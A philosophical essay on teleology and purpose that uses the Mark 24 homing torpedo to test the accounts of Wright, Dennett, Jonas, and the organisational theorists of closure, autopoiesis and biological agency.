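Wright argues in *Functions* (1973) that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. The engineers put the relay in the Mark 24 because it switches the rudder motor, so switching the motor is its function. The relay also clicks, but nobody installed it for the click, so clicking is not its function. The whole homing mechanism is likewise in the torpedo because it brings torpedoes to submarines, so that is its function.

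The "because" doesn't have to involve anyone's plans. An animal has a heart because hearts pumped blood in its ancestors, which therefore lived long enough to breed. Wright could use one formula for both hearts and relays, though the history involves natural selection for hearts and engineers for relays.

Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices poisonous gas leaking from a broken hose, but breathes it in and falls unconscious before he can mend the hose. The leak continues because it knocked him out, so the formula wrongly makes knocking him out its function. Wright's defenders usually reply that somebody or something must also have selected the thing over alternatives for its effect. The Mark 24's steering meets this extra condition, since factories copied a circuit that had worked in trials.

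### One turn of the rudder

Wright gave a similar analysis of behaviour. As Koons (1998) states it, behaviour occurs for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. Koons also finds this analysis in a 1964 book by Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists).

When a submarine lies to the left and the Mark 24's rudder swings left, the first condition is clearly met. The second is harder to judge. The rudder swings because the left signal is stronger, and we can test whether the turn's usefulness also matters by making the turn useless. If the propeller runs backward, a left rudder swings the nose to the right, away from the submarine. The left signal is still stronger, so the rudder stays left while the error grows. A helmsman would notice within seconds and turn the rudder the other way.

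So the second condition holds only indirectly, through the technician who wired the torpedo. The rudder goes left because of how he connected the leads, and he connected them that way because turning toward the louder side tends to bring a torpedo to its target.

Some machines' behavior could be explained partly by their own history, rather than only by their makers' choices. In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a device that changed its own connections more or less at random whenever its readings left a set range, until it found connections that kept them inside. A torpedo built on this principle could swap its own hydrophone leads if the error kept growing. Once it had settled, its rudder would go left because left turns had reduced the error earlier in the same run. The engineers would have set the limit on error but left the direction of the turn to this process.

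Wright thought that people extend the language of goals from human action to animals and machines. *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, a discussion note that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that his analysis doesn't fit human action and can't handle behaviour directed toward impossible goals. For example, an amateur trying to square the circle with ruler and compasses draws lines because he believes they will help, but none of them tends to bring him closer, because mathematicians have proved the task impossible. Wright's analysis can more easily handle a torpedo chasing a ship that is too fast for it, since turns of that type do tend to produce hits and the engineers wired the torpedo to make them for that reason.

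### A torpedo that nobody made

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. A storm could likewise throw the contents of a scrapyard together into a perfect Mark 24 torpedo, with a charged battery, and drop it into the sea near a submarine. This would practically never happen, but it is physically possible.

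The duplicate would home exactly as a factory-built torpedo would, but its wiring isn't there because of anything such wiring does. So on Wright's analysis, its relay has no function, and its rudder doesn't swing for the sake of reaching anything.

The first half of that verdict is plausible. If the storm had crossed the two hydrophone leads, the duplicate would have steered away from the noise, and it is hard to say what would have been wrong with it. A factory torpedo with crossed leads is defective because somebody meant it to steer toward the noise, but a storm has no intentions, so it could not have wired the duplicate incorrectly.

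The second half is much less plausible. A submarine captain who saw the duplicate turn after him each time he changed course would be foolish to conclude that it wasn't steering toward him. Its behaviour has a goal in the sense that Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to define. A historical analysis explains functions well, but it explains goals badly because having a goal in this sense depends on what the torpedo would do, whatever its origin.

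The duplicate could acquire a function later. If a crew fished it out, saw that it homed and kept it for that reason, it would be in their rack because it homes, even though its wiring had not changed. It would now serve the crew's end, which fits the more general claim Tugby defends in *Teleology*, that functions ultimately depend on goals.

### Three ways to predict a turn

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, gave a system's history less weight than how well people can predict its behavior. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, people predict what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent.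 They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and that nothing more is required.

The three stances can be tried on a Mark 24 whose target lies to the left, then crosses the torpedo's bow and comes out on the right:

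| Stance | What the predictor uses | What he predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sound at each hydrophone, the state of every component, the flow of water | The rudder angle and position at each instant |
| Design | The circuit moves the rudder toward the louder side | The rudder swings to the right, then returns as the signals even out |
| Intentional | The torpedo wants to reach the submarine and believes that it is now on the right | The torpedo turns right and goes after it |

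All three stances predict a right turn, but their predictions differ when something unusual happens. If the relay has corroded, only the physical stance gives the right prediction. Dennett's example is an alarm clock filled with liquid helium, whose behavior only physics could predict.

The intentional stance can also give the wrong prediction when the torpedo is working properly. If the submarine keeps moving to the right, a rational pursuer would aim ahead of it, but the Mark 24 pointed at the noise and followed a curve toward the stern. Someone using the stance can correct the prediction by adding that the torpedo believes at every moment that the submarine has just stopped, but they would think to add this only if they already knew how the steering worked.

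Someone with the wiring diagram gains almost nothing by supposing that the Mark 24 wants anything. Dennett says something similar about the thermostat, for which he considers the intentional stance a harmless aid that an engineer can do without. The supposition is more useful to the captain of the target submarine, who has never seen the weapon. If he supposes that it wants to reach him and finds him by sound, he will think of stopping his engines.

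Dennett does not attribute beliefs and desires to everything whose behaviour fits them. The lectern in his lecture room behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But describing it this way does not help anyone predict its behaviour, because everybody already knew it would stay put.

### Whether the purpose depends on who is watching

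On this account, the torpedo seems to have a goal from the captain's point of view but not from the engineer's. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions that critics have attacked, "often intemperately", the idea that having a mind depends on a stance others can choose whether to take.

The philosopher Robert Nozick sharpened the objection by imagining Martians who could predict all human behaviour by tracking particles, as an engineer might predict a thermostat. They would never need to mention beliefs or desires. If having beliefs depends on what a predictor needs, people would have none from the Martians' point of view.

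Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective matter, even though people choose whether to adopt it.

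The same holds for the torpedo. A Martian could calculate a thousand runs of the Mark 24, each with different currents and a different starting point, and never notice that the torpedo kept turning toward the noise. That regularity is still in the runs, even if the Martian can calculate every one of them without noticing it.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test of when a pattern is real. Data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. His example is a printed frame of 900 black and white dots. If the dots form regular bars with a few stray dots, a sender can transmit the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions in far fewer than the 900 bits needed to list every dot.

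If a torpedo's rudder is always hard left or hard right, recording the rudder's position every second for five minutes takes 300 bits. The record can be shorter if the receiver already knows which side was louder at each moment and the rule "rudder toward the louder side" fails only ten times. Nine bits are enough to identify any one of the 300 seconds, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more. If coin tosses had moved the rudder, the rule would fail about 150 times, and listing those failures would take about 1,350 bits, far more than the full record.

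The pattern in the torpedo's steering is real by Dennett's test, but the test is easy to pass, since a pendulum's swing and the straight track of a gyroscope torpedo also have short descriptions. The rule in the calculation belongs to the design stance and contains no reference to wanting. Adding that the torpedo wants to reach the noise would not shorten the message. The reply to Nozick defends the objectivity of a pattern, and for the Mark 24 that pattern is the goal-directedness that the systems theorists had already described without appealing to belief. Wallace (2024) applies real patterns to the objects that physicists recognise at different scales, and likewise concludes that these patterns give only part of the answer about what exists.

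For more complicated systems, the intentional stance shortens the description. Dennett illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens, and nothing is hidden. Yet somebody could in principle arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict the computer's next move by looking for a good one, instead of working out every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. The computer is trying to achieve checkmate, even though its cells only ever follow the rule. If that is right, a complete explanation of a torpedo in terms of voltages doesn't by itself rule out its having a purpose.

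Two observers may also find different patterns in the same data. One naval analyst might bet that T-5s head for ships and another that they head for the loudest noise. As long as few ships tow noisemakers, both will win most of their bets. Dennett thinks there may then be no grounds for calling either analyst wrong. He can accept this because he claims only that some descriptions predict better than others, not that every system has one exact set of goals.

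### Borrowed purposes

Many philosophers would say that this leaves out the main difference between a torpedo and its crew. A map is about a coastline only because people use it as a map, whereas a sailor's belief about the coastline needs no user. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", and they call the map's intentionality derived and the sailor's original. On this view, the torpedo's purpose is derived from that of the people who built and launched it, whose own purpose is original.

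Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attributes this position to John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske among others, and argues against it using the example of a vending machine. The machine, built in the United States, goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have the same weight and size as American quarters because American mints struck them from the same stock. If someone ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks there, the state that used to signal a quarter now signals a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and its new job depends on someone having chosen it for that job. If it had reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance of a local coin would have meant nothing.

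Dennett's opponents agree with all of this, because the example is a machine. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. He imagines someone who wants to be alive in 2401 and is put to sleep in a capsule inside a giant robot. For four centuries the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, with nobody awake to direct it. It will form goals of its own, and some may turn out badly for the sleeper. According to the doctrine of original purposes, all these goals are still derived from the sleeper's.

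But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in almost the same terms, as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to protect a sleeper, then people's purposes are derived too. Dennett accepts this conclusion, holding that nobody has original purposes in the demanding sense and that people differ from vending machines only in degree.

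A defender can object that the two cases of "derived" differ. An engineer has an end and builds a torpedo to serve it. Natural selection, as Dennett himself insists, has no ends, so it had none to pass on. It produced creatures with purposes of their own, just as a teacher may produce a love of chess in a pupil, which is the pupil's own even if the teacher has come to hate the game. The difference shows when the supposed source of the purpose is gone. If the war ended while a Mark 24 was in the water, the torpedo would hold its course, but there might be nobody left who wanted it to hit. An old man with no chance of having more children, however, still wants water when he is thirsty.

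Dennett calls the difficulty about the lender an embarrassment, but he answers that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing either. It favoured hearts because they moved blood, though it could not think about blood. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest for a good reason it knows nothing about, while a cold-blooded murderer knows exactly what he is doing and why. Dennett agrees that the difference is vast, but he sees a range of cases between them and no point at which borrowed purposes become original.

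A defender of original purpose can accept that it has no sharp starting point. Latin and French are different languages, even though one turned into the other without any child speaking a different language from its parents. But the defender must still explain what a murderer has that a cuckoo chick lacks, and calling it "original purpose" doesn't explain it. Many defenders, like Jonas, appeal to what people know of their own aims from within. Dennett denies that this knowledge has any special authority, since people can be wrong about what they want.

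Dretske took a middle position. In a letter that Dennett quotes, he allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. It would have to learn, so that its internal states came to have their effects because of what had happened to the device itself. The torpedo that rewires its own leads would be a very simple candidate. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the time when a signal is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks where the learning ends. Dennett agreed, and added that if learning could give one animal original intentionality, natural selection could give it to a species.

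If the difference is one of degree, it matters how far up the scale a torpedo comes. Dennett suggests judging this by how few other things a device could be controlling. A thermostat's signal is about the temperature of a room only because someone has attached it to a heat sensor and a boiler, and the same device could regulate the water in a tank. If it also had eyes to detect shivering people, a way to hear complaints, some geographical information and the job of buying its own fuel, there would be far fewer other things it could be controlling. The Mark 24's steering circuit is near the bottom of this scale, because a technician could make it compare two lamps by changing its receptors. Dennett's argument removes one reason for denying the torpedo a purpose, namely that somebody built it for a use, but by his measure it had only about as much purpose as a thermostat.

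## Need and self-maintenance as conditions for having a purpose

Dennett's improved thermostat buys its own fuel, but if the fuel ran out, the thermostat would be unharmed and only the people in the house would suffer. Jonas thought that a thing can have a purpose only if it needs something, and that all living things have needs but machines do not.

### Why outcomes matter to an organism

A living body constantly wears out and has to replace itself. A man's red blood cells last about four months, so his bone marrow makes roughly two million new ones every second from what he eats. If he stops breathing for long, he cannot be revived. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", a phrase that Sachs puts at the centre of his critique of cybernetics. An organism is partly free of its surroundings because it stays the same organism while the matter in it changes, but it depends on them for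 all the new matter.

Jonas argued that a machine exists whether or not it is running. A Mark 24 torpedo could sit in a depot all winter and be the same torpedo in spring. When it ran, energy from its battery passed through the motor and propeller without becoming part of either, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it.

This difference underlies Jonas's account of behaviour. The cyberneticists described both animals and torpedoes as a receptor coupled to an effector. Jonas thought that perception and movement become purposive only when need or emotion joins them. A fox that smells a hare sets off after it when hungry, but may go to sleep if it has just eaten. The Mark 24's rudder moved toward the louder side whatever state the rest of the torpedo was in.

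An engineer could add something that resembles hunger, such as a gauge that made the torpedo steer for a charging station when its battery was low. Jonas would deny that a low reading is a need, because a torpedo with a flat battery still exists. So his argument depends on self-renewal, not on how many signals lie between receptor and effector:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps renewing itself.
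2. Some outcomes therefore help to keep it in existence and others threaten it, so outcomes matter to it.
3. Perception and movement are purposive only in something to which outcomes matter.
4. A machine exists whether it runs or rests, so no outcome matters to it.
5. Therefore nothing that a machine registers or does is purposive on the machine's own account.

A homing torpedo seems to be the clearest case of a machine whose homing works against its own survival. A hit destroys it, while a torpedo that misses sinks to the seabed and may last for decades.

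The contrast between running and resting is less sharp than Jonas's argument requires. A tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out until it has no detectable metabolism, then revive years later in water. While dry, it resembles the torpedo in the depot. Jonas could answer that a dried tardigrade has no needs or purposes either. Once it revives, it has to feed and rebuild itself or die, whereas the torpedo doesn't rebuild any part of itself even at full speed. The two should therefore be compared when they are active.

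The second step has a more serious gap. A puddle dries up without rain, but rain doesn't matter to the puddle. Here Jonas appealed to what people know about life from being alive themselves. Later theorists tried to distinguish organisms from puddles without relying on that knowledge.

### Closure of constraints

The most developed attempt is the organisational approach of the philosophers and theoretical biologists Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich. Its basic concept is the constraint, which Bich (2024) defines in *Organisational teleology 2.0* as a material structure that makes a process possible by limiting its outcomes, and that is unchanged by the process while the process lasts. A water pipe is a constraint because it directs the flow and the flow doesn't alter it in the time it takes to fill a bucket. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a chemical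 reaction in a cell and the reaction leaves it unchanged, although it will eventually wear out.

Montévil and Mossio gave the formal account in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). Constraints achieve closure when they depend on one another for their existence. Each owes its production or upkeep to at least one other in the set, and that one depends in turn, directly or through further constraints, on the first. Three constraints in a bacterium form a simplified circle of this kind, which the Mark 24's components do not:

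| Constraint | Process it channels | What makes or renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | Keeps the cell's ingredients from drifting apart | Enzymes that produce its fats |
| Those enzymes | The reactions that produce the fats | Ribosomes, which build proteins |
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | Other ribosomes, with ingredients that the membrane holds in |
| Torpedo's wiring | Electric current | A factory or a technician |
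| Torpedo's relay | Power to the rudder motor | A factory or a technician |
| Torpedo's rudder | Water flowing past the tail | A factory or a technician |

If the enzymes in the bacterium failed, its membrane would decay, the ingredients would leak away and the ribosomes would have nothing to build with. The constraints form a closed circle only in the sense that they depend on one another, since the cell still has to take in sugar and release waste and heat.

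The torpedo has many constraints, and its steering forms a loop, but the parts of that loop depend on one another for what they do, not for their existence. If a hydrophone lead comes loose, the rudder turns the wrong way, but it doesn't decay for lack of a signal. The torpedo therefore fails the condition that its parts depend on one another for their production and upkeep. According to Sachs, cybernetics described information going round a fixed structure, whereas the circle in an organism maintains the structure itself.

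Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use closure to identify an organism's goal with the conditions that its existence depends on and its activity helps to maintain. By this test, the purposes of knives and torpedoes are extrinsic, because neither has its own upkeep as its goal.

Bich also distinguishes teleology from "directionality", which is only convergence on a final state. Considered apart from its users, a torpedo that keeps turning toward a noise has directionality in his sense. Braithwaite and Nagel called much the same thing goal-directedness. Everyone in this part of the dispute agrees about how the torpedo behaves.

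A candle flame comes closer to maintaining itself than the torpedo does, although it doesn't steer toward anything. Its heat melts the wax, which rises through the wick and feeds the flame. So homing can occur without self-maintenance, and some degree of self-maintenance can occur without homing. Proponents of the organisational approach disagree about whether a flame does enough to count as having a purpose, and Mossio and Bich leave the question open. Justin Garson, a philosopher outside that approach, has objected that many simple and plainly lifeless systems achieve closure. If he is right, a test based on closure would exclude the torpedo and include the bacterium, but it would also include some unlikely things.

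Bich himself now considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose, because an organism has to adjust to changing conditions as well as rebuild its parts. A bacterium that always did the same things at the same rate would soon die. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes the enzymes for digesting milk sugar mainly when milk sugar is present and glucose, a better food, is scarce. Bich therefore bases purpose on regulatory control, an organism's ability to adjust its own processes and behaviour in ways that keep it alive.

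On Bich's revised account, the cyberneticists were right to connect purpose with control, but they left out the requirement that the control help maintain the system that exercises it. The Mark 24 torpedo controlled its heading well, but that control did not help maintain the torpedo.

### Maturana and Varela change the verdict

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living thing as autopoietic, or self-producing. It is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes. But they concluded that living things have no purposes, because each reaction in a cell depends on the molecules present at the time and nothing in the cell refers to a later state. They thought purpose belongs to an observer's description, which relates what a thing does to some wider setting. On this view neither the bacterium nor the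 torpedo has a purpose, even though only the bacterium produces itself.

After reading Jonas, Varela changed his mind about whether organisms have purposes. In a 2002 paper, published the year after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that they do. An organism has to keep producing itself or it will break down, and this gives it a point of view from which things are good or bad. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that needs it.

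The description of the cell barely changed between the two verdicts, so it is doubtful that a description of self-production can establish by itself that a cell has purposes. Weber and Varela based the rest of their case on Jonas's appeal to what humans know about life from being alive. Villalobos and Ward objected in 2015 that this applies what humans know about themselves to all of life, which they said a science should avoid.

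Sachs thinks the organisational approach lets him keep the conclusion without that step. Closure makes an organism partly independent of its surroundings, because it cushions the organism against many outside changes. But the organism is also open to energy and matter, and it depends on its surroundings for the supplies it needs to renew its constraints as they wear out. This combination of independence and dependence is what Jonas meant by needful freedom. A biologist could establish both by experiment, without relying on his own experience of hunger.

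That argument is convincing about freedom and dependence. It explains why sugar affects whether the bacterium survives, but not obviously why survival should matter to the bacterium. Sachs concedes in a note that the approach may identify the kind of circular causation behind purposes without explaining how purposes arise from it.

A defender can reply that the puddle does nothing to collect rain, while the bacterium swims toward sugar, takes it in and uses it to rebuild the parts it swims with. Perhaps an outcome matters to a thing whenever it affects an existence the thing is working to maintain, and there is nothing more to explain. Someone who thinks that mattering requires feeling won't accept this, and Jonas probably wouldn't have either, since he attributed some inwardness, however faint, to all living things. Sachs has explained one half of Jonas's notion of need and left the other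 half to philosophers. The choice between these views makes little difference for the torpedo, because it doesn't work to maintain itself and there is no reason to think it feels.

### The bee that stings and the man who gives up his life

When a worker honeybee stings an intruding mammal, the barbs on her sting hold it in the skin. As she pulls away, the sting tears out of her body, and she dies. If an organism's goal is always its own maintenance, her attack either has no goal or has a goal that isn't hers.

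One reply is to look for closure in the colony. Workers build the comb and feed the larvae, which become workers, so the colony renews its members much as a body renews its cells. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems, might achieve closure. The sting would then help maintain the colony. But this makes the bee like a torpedo that a navy uses up to protect a convoy. She serves the colony's purpose, and it is no longer clear that she has one of her own. The same reasoning would apply to most of what she does, since she also carries most of her nectar home for others.

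The better reply separates what makes a purpose possible from what the purpose is about. Need may be what makes something a subject, to which outcomes can matter at all, but something other than survival can then matter more to it. The willing soldier in Jonas's manned torpedo has the purpose of sinking the ship, even though the explosion that sinks it also kills him. So a torpedo's destruction by its own success doesn't show that it has no purpose. The difference is that the soldier had been eating, sleeping and perhaps hoping to get home before he gave that up, while the torpedo had never been trying to keep anything.

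If purposes can be about anything, as this reply allows, then a person's need for food and air doesn't explain why he wants to sink a ship. The organisational approach therefore needs an account of how other ends develop out of self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and Rama offer one, based on habits. A habit tends to maintain itself, because repeating an action strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it and often alters the surroundings to suit it. They compare it to a river deepening its own bed. A single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, but an animal's habits support and limit one another, and together they form a web with its own conditions of survival. Particular goals are part of this web. A violinist practises for a concert, which helps her keep her place in an orchestra, and much of her daily life depends on that place. She may play through an injury to keep it, and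 in extreme cases a person may die rather than abandon a way of life.

The same web can explain mistakes that don't threaten survival. A baby of about nine months who has found a toy several times under one cloth will often reach for that cloth again, even after watching someone hide the toy under another. Barandiaran and Rama treat this as a failure to coordinate the goal of getting the toy with a habit of reaching that had served that goal until then. The baby has made a mistake by his own standards, though missing the toy does his body no harm.

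They also set out three requirements for purposive behaviour. An action has to be directed at a particular goal from the start, adjust to disturbances or switch methods on the way, and end in a way that depends on the goal, whether by success, further attempts or giving up. The T-5 did well on the second, and on one of its settings it returned to its gyroscope course when it lost the sound, which looks a little like giving up. With a few more circuits, a homing device might satisfy all three as far as anyone could observe, but it would still lack a web of activities that its homing helped to maintain.

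Nahas explains the same cases differently, arguing that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over the whole life cycle. A worker bee's fatal sting is part of how she lives, just as dying after spawning is part of how a Pacific salmon lives. He thinks the organisational approach gives a good physical account of what an agent is, but that this account leaves it with a narrow view of what agents can aim at. The ecological approach, which he develops, has a richer view of their aims but risks leaving it unclear which things are agents.

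The Mark 24 torpedo illustrates that risk. It circled at a set depth, homed when it detected a sound and exploded when it hit. These activities fit together, and a generous enough observer could call them a short way of life. Nahas can answer that they fit together only in the lives of the people who wanted submarines sunk. But to explain why the bee's activities are part of her own life and the torpedo's are not part of a life of its own, he needs something like the bee's continual work of keeping herself alive. Self-maintenance seems better at explaining why there is a subject at all, though the idea of a way of life seems better at describing what a subject's purposes can include.

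### A machine that recharges and repairs itself

Jonas's fourth step applies to all machines, but he had in mind machines that do nothing to keep themselves going. Some do a little, such as the small wheeled robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built in the late 1940s and called tortoises. They were meant to steer into a lighted hutch and recharge when their batteries ran low.

Suppose engineers removed the explosive from a Mark 24 torpedo and put a noisy beacon on an underwater charging station, so that the torpedo homed on the station and recharged. Its hydrophones, relay and rudder would work exactly as they did when it homed on submarines, but the homing would now keep the torpedo running. So a complete description of how a device homes doesn't show whether the homing helps to maintain it.

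Recharging isn't what Jonas meant by self-renewal. A tortoise that fails to reach its hutch stops, but it will run again if someone charges it a month later. Charging restores its energy without renewing any of its parts, so there is no closure.

A machine that could repair itself would come closer to self-maintenance. It might have wheels, two arms and a store of spare parts. Each arm could replace the other, both could replace the wheels, and the wheels would carry the arms to the store, so the arms and wheels would depend on one another for their upkeep. The spares would come from a factory, but no animal makes everything it consists of either. People, for example, have to get vitamin C ready-made from their food. A spare arm is a far more finished product than a vitamin, but the difference is one of degree.

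The last machine in this series would make all its parts from scrap metal, and the parts would wear out so quickly that it would exist only as long as it kept making them. Mossio and Bich accept that, on their theory, teleology would occur outside biology if self-constraint turned out to occur there. They add that any material system complex enough for closure would probably be alive, or at the edge of being alive.

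Jonas could say that a machine that renews itself is alive and has purposes, but then his argument applies only to machines that don't renew themselves. Or he could say that the machine still doesn't feel need. In that case self-renewal is not enough for having a purpose, and he has to explain how we know that a bacterium feels need and the machine doesn't. The first answer fits his emphasis on metabolism better.

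Even a self-renewing torpedo wouldn't automatically have the purpose of hitting ships. On the organisational approach, its own goal would be to keep itself in existence, and detonating a warhead would destroy it. No existing homing weapon does anything like this, but if a torpedo rebuilt its hull with steel salvaged from ships it rammed, reaching a ship would matter to it in the same sense that reaching sugar matters to a bacterium.

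### Disputes about drawing the line at life

McShea and Babcock reject the assumption that living things are teleological and everything else only appears to be. They consider it one of four false dichotomies that have distorted the subject. On their field theory, a bacterium following a trail of food and a torpedo following a ship's sound differ only in degree. They also say that the bacterium can't literally seek, know or try.

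An organisational theorist can agree with nearly all of this. The torpedo and the bacterium both return to their paths, but only the bacterium will disintegrate if it fails to arrive. McShea and Babcock have shown that living and non-living things can share one property, but it doesn't follow that they can share every property relevant to purpose. Self-maintenance may also be less a matter of degree than persistence is, since on the original version of the organisational account, as Bich describes it, a system either determines itself or it doesn't.

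Other critics think that Jonas and his successors are wrong to credit bacteria with purposes of their own. In *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) argue against treating all organisms as agents. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other is cognitive and occurs only in animals with complex nervous systems, perhaps very few of them. They think yeast, ferns and mammals have nothing else in common that a notion of agency would explain. In their view, the claim that an organism determines itself is either untestable or a roundabout way of asking which mechanisms do what.

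They also criticise explaining a complex trait by supposing that simpler things have a little of it. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing about flight. The same objection would apply to explaining human purposes by attributing faint ones to bacteria or torpedoes. It has less force against McShea and Babcock's claim about persistence, because an experimenter can measure persistence in both a torpedo and a bird.

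DiFrisco and Gawne add that an organism's own benefit is a poor guide to what its behaviour is for. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. The behaviour is adaptive if it results in more offspring, whatever it does to the male. Like the bee's case, this is evidence against any theory on which every goal is self-maintenance, but not against the weaker claim that only a self-maintaining thing can have goals of its own.

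In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that the critique's target is too broad, though he agrees that anyone who claimed that neither mechanisms nor natural selection could explain agency would need strong proof. The organisational approach makes no such claim about mechanisms, since closure is itself a claim about how parts produce one another. But the critics' question about what the notion of agency adds still applies to it. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific account of agency has to find a place for agency among causes and show that explanations need it. Closure is a good attempt at the first. The second is harder, because a biologist who has traced how the membrane, enzymes and ribosomes sustain one another may feel no need to add that the bacterium has a purpose.

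The argument was still going on in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine (2026) reported DiFrisco's view that agency is a psychological concept and that extending it to all of life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every organism. If he is right, need is irrelevant to whether something has a purpose in the psychological sense. The bacterium and the torpedo both have feedback but no such purpose, while the soldier has one because he can think about sinking the ship.

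The organisational theorists' best answer is that natural selection can't explain as much as DiFrisco and Gawne claim, because it operates only on things that already maintain themselves and reproduce. The storm that threw together a Mark 24 from scrap could in principle throw together a bacterium. The bacterium would have no ancestors, so its swimming toward sugar would not be an adaptation, but it would still die without the sugar. The torpedo would steer toward a submarine just as reliably, but its continued existence would not depend on reaching it.
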